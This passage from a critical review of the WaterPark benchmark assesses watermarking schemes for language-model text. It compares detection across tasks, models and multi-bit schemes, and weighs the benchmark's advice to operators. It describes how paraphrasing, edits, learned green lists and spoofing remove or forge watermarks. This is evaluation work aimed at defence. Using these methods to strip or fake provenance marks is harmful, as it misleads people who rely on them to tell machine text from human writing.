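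Other figures also look noisy. On LLaMA, RDF's detection rate rose from 0.79 to 0.89 after the attacker added typos, while SIR's fell from 0.57 to below 0.1 when the attacker only contracted or expanded a few phrases. Large gaps, such as those between RDF and UB on Qwen, probably reflect real differences in robustness, but gaps of a few percentage points do not justify choosing one scheme over another.

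### Why question answering gives weaker watermarks

Before any attack, the type of text already affects detection. On Qwen, most schemes did worse at answering questions than at summarising papers.

| Scheme | Paper summaries | Story writing | General questions | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.986 | 0.978 |
| RDF | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.945 | 0.934 |
| TGRL | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.926 | 0.934 |
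| UG | 0.993 | 0.981 | 0.864 | 0.891 |
| SIR | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.566 | 0.631 |
| UPV | 0.400 | 0.560 | 0.460 | 0.430 |

Liang and colleagues explain that an answer often needs particular terms and set phrases, while a summary can state the same findings in many ways. In *Invisible Entropy*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem for green-list schemes in low-entropy (highly predictable) text.

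A test that varied the sampling temperature supports this explanation. A higher temperature makes the model's choice of words more random. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.3 on OPT-1.3B increased TGRL's detection rate by about 0.05. UPV's rate fell, which Liang and colleagues again attribute to its trained detector.

The main experiment used one of the easiest tasks for most schemes. A watermark that starts with less evidence should fail sooner when someone edits the text, so the main table probably overstates how well these schemes would protect a question-answering service.

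*EntroBench* (Qin, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, examines this more systematically, testing eight schemes on seven tasks at three levels of entropy. It tuned each scheme's settings instead of using the defaults, which makes its comparison fairer than WaterPark's. No scheme performed consistently across the three levels, and the trade-off between detection and output quality varied by task.

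Qin and colleagues also found that people can substantially weaken a watermark through common uses of a model's text, without meaning to hide its origin. WaterPark presents its edits as attacks, but some of them, such as changing a few words or pasting a passage into a longer document, are part of ordinary writing. A missed watermark therefore doesn't show that anyone tried to remove it.

### Schemes that carry longer messages

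CTWL, the only one of the taxonomy's two multi-bit schemes with reported attack results, was more fragile than the one-bit schemes. Copy-pasting brought its detection rate close to zero, and typos, swaps, lower-casing, Dipper and translation also reduced it severely. CTWL worked well on OPT before any attack, but its detection rate on Llama2-7B was extremely low, and it failed completely on question answering. The likely reason is again that Llama2-7B is more predictable. Its perplexity was about 6, half that of OPT on the same test text.

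One older scheme is weak evidence about multi-bit watermarks in general, but newer ones have struggled too. In *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) embedded 32-bit messages in answers of 250 to 350 tokens, using settings that changed the text very little. If each token carries one bit of the message, a 300-token text has only about nine tokens per bit, and a message such as a user ID is of little use unless every bit is right.

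They compared their own scheme with six others, including MPAC. After an attacker deleted 10% of the words, their scheme recovered 71% of the bits correctly and MPAC recovered 61%. Guessing would give 50%. None of the seven schemes recovered whole messages after these deletions. If errors in different bits were independent, 71% accuracy would give a correct 32-bit message about once in 60,000 attempts. Paraphrasing with GPT-5-mini reduced every scheme's bit accuracy to between 50% and 51%. In May 2026, Gloaguen and colleagues called robust multi-bit watermarking "still an open problem" under these conditions.

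Results from September 2026 are better for light edits. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee et al., 2026) spreads several bits of the message over each token and adds redundant bits so the decoder can correct some errors. The decoder also gives more weight to bits with clearer evidence. With 16-bit messages in 200-token texts, the scheme recovered 96.6% of messages before any attack and 86.0% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words. The earlier scheme BiMark recovered 30.7% after the same attack. BiMark was among the schemes that recovered no whole messages in the May tests, so part of the improvement since then comes from the shorter message and other differences in set-up.

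Inserted and deleted words also misalign multi-bit schemes that read the message at fixed positions. *Look It Up* (2026), which studies short texts such as reviews and social media posts, recommends comparing messages by edit distance, as RDF's detector does with tokens. It reports meaningful robustness to deletions and to light paraphrasing that changes 10% of the tokens, but does not test heavy paraphrasing by other models. *CORE-BREW* (2026), which presents another multi-bit scheme, is also designed for moderate edits and acknowledges that sufficiently aggressive rewriting can destroy most token-level watermarks.

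## The recommendations and how well they are supported

Liang and colleagues give separate advice to operators, who run watermarks, and to researchers, who test them. Operators should:

- choose a scheme by the attacks they expect: RDF or UG for paraphrasing and text mixing, TGRL for small changes such as lower-casing;
- avoid UPV and SIR where attacks are likely;
- add a second detector, especially if the scheme's own detector is unstable;
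- look at the worst detection rate under combined and intense attacks, at a low false positive rate, as well as the overall rate;
- prefer UG or RDF where running costs matter.

Researchers should test several language models on several kinds of task and report detection at a fixed false positive rate alongside the ROC curve. They should also vary and combine attacks, and measure text quality in several ways, with human judges if possible. The study only partly follows this advice. It does not test attacks on every model with every task, and its quality measures are all automatic.

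### Choosing a scheme

The advice to avoid SIR has good independent support. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested seven automated ways of editing watermarks out of text written by Llama-3.1-70B. On average, the seven methods removed SIR's watermark 44% of the time, TGRL's 24% of the time and Adaptive's 10% of the time. Adaptive places its watermark where the model has many plausible choices.

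The evidence on UPV and RDF is less consistent. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a way for an organisation to check its documents for a watermark without showing them to the company that holds the key. In that work, they replaced 30% of the eligible words in watermarked texts with synonyms. Given enough text, UPV still detected more than 85% of them, while RDF stayed below 70%. WaterPark's synonym test on Qwen had the opposite result, with detection rates of 99% for RDF and 38% for UPV.

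Differences in set-up probably explain part of this reversal. In WaterPark's Qwen tests, UPV missed most watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate, even before an attack. Luan and colleagues kept UPV's default threshold, which wrongly flagged only 0.17% of a million unwatermarked texts. UPV's poor results in WaterPark may therefore come partly from the implementation or the settings.

RDF is also hard to describe as lightweight, though Liang and colleagues use that word for both UG and RDF. On 500-token texts, Luan and colleagues measured 24 seconds per detection for RDF, compared with about 0.1 seconds for a version of TGRL and 0.01 seconds for UPV. RDF also took about 30 seconds to prepare before producing its first token. UPV is slow too, but during generation, where each token took 361 milliseconds instead of 25. The word "lightweight" suits UG much better, because its detector only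 has to look up tokens in one fixed list.

The advice to use TGRL against lower-casing, contraction and expansion is poorly supported, because GO detected more of the texts altered in these ways on all three of WaterPark's models. The advice on choosing a scheme does not mention GO, although GO also does well by the worst-case standard. Excluding text mixing, its lowest detection rate under any single attack in the full results was 0.56, compared with 0.34 for UG and 0.01 for RDF.

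The main argument for UG and RDF over GO comes from WaterPark's harder tests, which combine attacks or use a stand-in detector to guide them. These attacks reduced detection much further for most schemes, but UG and RDF remained the most detectable. The case for UG is stronger because RDF failed almost completely under translation on one model.

Later results weaken that claim as well. When Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite the text, UG lost 75% to 98% of its detections and TGRL lost 67% to 88%, depending on which model had written the original. UG did worse than TGRL on two of the three models, so an operator cannot rely on a fixed green list to keep text detectable after this kind of rewriting.

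An operator who follows the worst-case advice must also decide how low the false positive rate should be. One per cent is too high for a service that checks millions of texts, but a much lower rate is hard to verify. Luan and colleagues set a variant of TGRL to a nominal rate of one false alarm in 100,000 and ran it on a million unwatermarked texts. It should have raised about 10 false alarms, but it raised 136. WaterPark's effectiveness tests used 1,000 prompts, far too few to reveal an error like this.

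### Robustness and text quality

Liang and colleagues report a trade-off between robustness and fidelity, which is how close a watermarked text stays to the original. They rate TGRL, UG, SIR and UPV as high in fidelity but weaker in robustness. RDF and GO resist attacks better but have much lower MAUVE and P-SP scores.

Two of the seven schemes do not fit this pattern. UG is in the high-fidelity group, yet the same paper recommends it for its robustness. UB has low fidelity but is also fragile, and Liang and colleagues call it an outlier.

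A more basic problem is that BERTScore and P-SP compare each watermarked text with only one unwatermarked text for the same prompt. A model that answers a prompt twice will usually produce two different texts, and neither is worse for differing from the other. RDF and GO change only the random draw, so their texts may differ from the unwatermarked text about as much as a second ordinary answer would. A low similarity score would then reflect only this ordinary variation.

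This objection applies less to MAUVE, which compares whole collections of text. A scheme that perfectly preserved the model's distribution should score well on it, so the low scores of RDF and GO need an explanation. The cause may be that both schemes reuse random numbers, which can make a collection more repetitive even if each text is fine on its own.

Liang and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to the requirement that the watermark leave the model's distribution unchanged on average, and they infer an inherent trade-off between quality and this property. The inference doesn't hold, because text drawn from the model's own distribution has the model's own quality on average. Comparing two sets of unwatermarked answers would show how far the scores drop without a watermark, but Liang and colleagues describe no such baseline.

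RDF's results are confusing on tests that do not use a reference text. In Luan and colleagues' experiments, it raised perplexity from 5.1 to 23.7 and cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 81% to 2%. A scheme that keeps the model's probabilities should leave accuracy roughly unchanged, so a drop this large suggests a fault in the implementation or its settings. It also makes the same study's synonym result for RDF less reliable.

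UG also lowers text quality, as measured by perplexity. In *CEFW* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), it raised perplexity on general web text from 4.4 to 6.3 with OPT-2.7B and from 3.1 to 4.0 with Llama 3 8B. High similarity scores in WaterPark therefore don't mean that UG leaves the text unaffected.

### Adding a second detector

Liang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, as a second, generic detector. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 97.0% to 99.9% of texts, with the lowest rate for GO and the highest for UG.

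Liang and colleagues then paraphrased the watermarked texts with Dipper at DP-40 and ran both detectors. For every scheme, the two together missed fewer than 7% of the texts. The generic detector helped most with UB and UPV, whose own detectors perform poorly on Dipper's paraphrases, and it was less effective than RDF's own detector. They conclude that a second detector can protect vulnerable schemes.

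But the watermarked texts all came from OPT-1.3B and the unwatermarked ones from ChatGPT. OPT-1.3B is a small, early model that writes much less fluently than ChatGPT, so the classifier could have succeeded by telling the two models apart without learning anything about watermarks.

The results for individual schemes make this more likely. RDF is designed to leave almost no trace of the watermark in a single text for a classifier without the key, yet the classifier detected 98.1% of RDF's texts. Its success rates were also nearly the same for seven schemes that work in very different ways. Running the classifier on unwatermarked text from OPT-1.3B would be a simple check. If it flagged most of that text too, it would be recognising the model rather than the watermark.

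The design follows Liang and colleagues' assumption that an attacker has no unwatermarked text from the target model. That is reasonable for an attacker who trains a stand-in detector, but an operator controls the model and can switch the watermark off to produce unwatermarked training examples.

A classifier that recognises a model's style could still help an operator find that model's output. But it would be an ordinary detector of machine text, the kind of tool watermarks are meant to replace. Its false positive rate on human writing is also unknown, because Liang and colleagues set the threshold using ChatGPT's text.

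Using two detectors can also increase false alarms. If each has a false positive rate of 1% and an operator flags a text when either one fires, the combined rate can reach 2%, or 1.99% (1 − 0.99²) if the errors are independent. The university that checks 10,000 human-written essays would then wrongly flag about 200 instead of 100. Setting each detector to 0.5% would keep the combined rate at or below 1%, but each would catch fewer watermarked texts. Liang and colleagues say that a generic detector improves detection without much loss of precision, but the results they cite include only its detection rates.

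### Attackers with strong language models

WaterPark includes one test with a stronger model. For each scheme, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase 100 watermarked texts that the detector had caught. A single rewrite cut every scheme's detection rate below 30%. After a few rounds, even the rates for UG and GO were below 15%.

This result has little influence on the advice because the threat model covers only attackers whose language model is weaker than the target. The rationale is that anyone with a better model could have it write the text, as Harel-Canada and colleagues also argue. The first version of the WaterPark paper recommended using strong paraphrasers to find the lower bound of a scheme's robustness, but the final guidelines recommend that researchers concentrate on attacks that need few resources.

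The argument works for a student who wants a passable essay, since any good model can write one. It is weaker when the content is harder to produce than to reword. Someone may need the strongest model to solve a hard problem or analyse a long document, but only a weaker one to reword the answer. The argument therefore depends on how capable a model must be to erase a watermark without spoiling the text.

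Luan and colleagues' results suggest that even an older model can remove watermarks by paraphrasing. They paraphrased watermarked text with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, and with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. None of the watermarks they tested, including RDF, UPV and two versions of TGRL, remained reliably detectable. Their own scheme detected fewer than 10% of the texts after either model's rewrite.

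These rewrites also fall outside WaterPark's threat model, because the original text came from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that is probably weaker than either paraphraser. But the limit on the paraphraser's capability depends on the target model. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so using a paraphraser of that level against one of them would be within the threat model. Luan and colleagues did not test whether the rewritten text would keep the quality of a leading model's answer.

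The results in *Sandcastles in the Storm* are much more favourable to watermarks. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the theoretical claim that an attacker can erase any watermark through a long series of small edits, as long as a judge rejects edits that lower quality. In their experiments, automated removal succeeded 26% of the time on average. Ten volunteers then compared the originals with up to 20 successful texts from each combination of scheme and editing method. They judged about 60% of the edited texts worse than the originals, which lowered the estimated success rate to 10%.

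Several differences help to reconcile this with the VOW tests:

- The edits came from word-level tools and paraphrasers much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the text, so this attacker fits WaterPark's assumptions.
- The average covers 21 combinations, including methods that almost never worked. The most effective combination succeeded 75% of the time, or 49% after the quality review.
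- The volunteers asked whether a text was as good as the original in style, fluency and relevance, while Luan and colleagues checked mainly whether it kept its meaning and length.

The quality estimates are also rough, because for some combinations the volunteers had only one or two texts to review.

Li and colleagues' 2026 tests fall between the two. They counted an attack as successful only if it removed the watermark and an automatic judge gave the resulting text an acceptable score. Under the default quality setting, rewriting by a language model succeeded on 40% to 85% of general web texts, depending on the scheme and the model. But an automatic judge may be too lenient. The best one Harel-Canada and colleagues tried had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 77% against human verdicts.

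The 10% figure therefore applies to a fairly weak attacker and should not reassure an operator whose users have access to a capable paraphraser. Luan and colleagues point out that a negative result after heavy rewriting is weak evidence of whether the original text had a watermark.

### What leaving out spoofing changes

In *MarkSec*, published in September 2026, Li and colleagues call WaterPark "the closest prior platform" to their own. They credit it with including a broad set of removal attacks and examining how design affects robustness. They criticize earlier platforms for giving little support for evaluating different kinds of attack separately.

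MarkSec has separate tracks for general removal, for stealing information about the watermark, and for using that information to remove or spoof it. Attackers differ in how much access they have. One may have only the text, while another can send the model many queries or see its token probabilities. A single ranking would make the second attacker look more skilful when it only had more access.

The separate tracks also show that WaterPark's narrower scope matters most for spoofing, because a scheme can resist removal well and still be easy to forge. For TGRL, leaving out removal methods based on stolen information matters fairly little. The best of these methods did about as well as general paraphrasing, finishing ahead by 13 and 3 percentage points at two of four settings and behind by 2 or 3 points at the others.

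MarkSec counts an attack as successful only if it removes the watermark and leaves the text usable. The attack that removed the most watermarks on general web text was not the most successful by this measure. WaterPark reports detection and quality separately, so some of the texts that escape detection may be too poor for an attacker to use.

Zhang and colleagues tested paraphrasing and forgery on the same schemes, and their results are relevant to the advice to prefer UG. Their paraphrasing score is the share of above-chance AUC that remains after a Dipper rewrite. Their forgery score is 0 if the detector separates forged text from unwatermarked text perfectly, and 1 if it does no better than chance. The figures below are for OPT-2.7B on general web text.

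| Scheme | Resistance to paraphrasing | Resistance to forgery |
|---|---|---|
| UG | 0.986 | 0.000 |
| TGRL, using the previous token | 0.647 | 0.000 |
| TGRL, using the token four places back | 0.355 | 0.678 |

UG's fixed green list explains both of its scores, because a paraphrase cannot change the list and a forger who learns it can use it in every text. Making the list depend on a more distant token hides the pattern better but makes the watermark easier to break. Zhang and colleagues designed a scheme to balance these effects, but most of the trade-off remained. In the equivalent setting, their scheme scored 0.443 for paraphrasing and 0.664 for forgery.

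Using more earlier tokens as context does not guarantee protection against spoofing. In Li and colleagues' test, the most successful spoofing method fooled the detector about equally often whether TGRL used one earlier token or three. That method needed access to token probabilities, which an operator could withhold.

Whether WaterPark's preference for UG suits an operator therefore depends on which error the operator is more worried about. UG is a reasonable candidate if the main concern is machine text passing as human and heavy rewriting is unlikely. It is a poor choice if the operator could be blamed for messages its model never wrote, though the robustness scores for RDF and GO don't show whether either would be safer.
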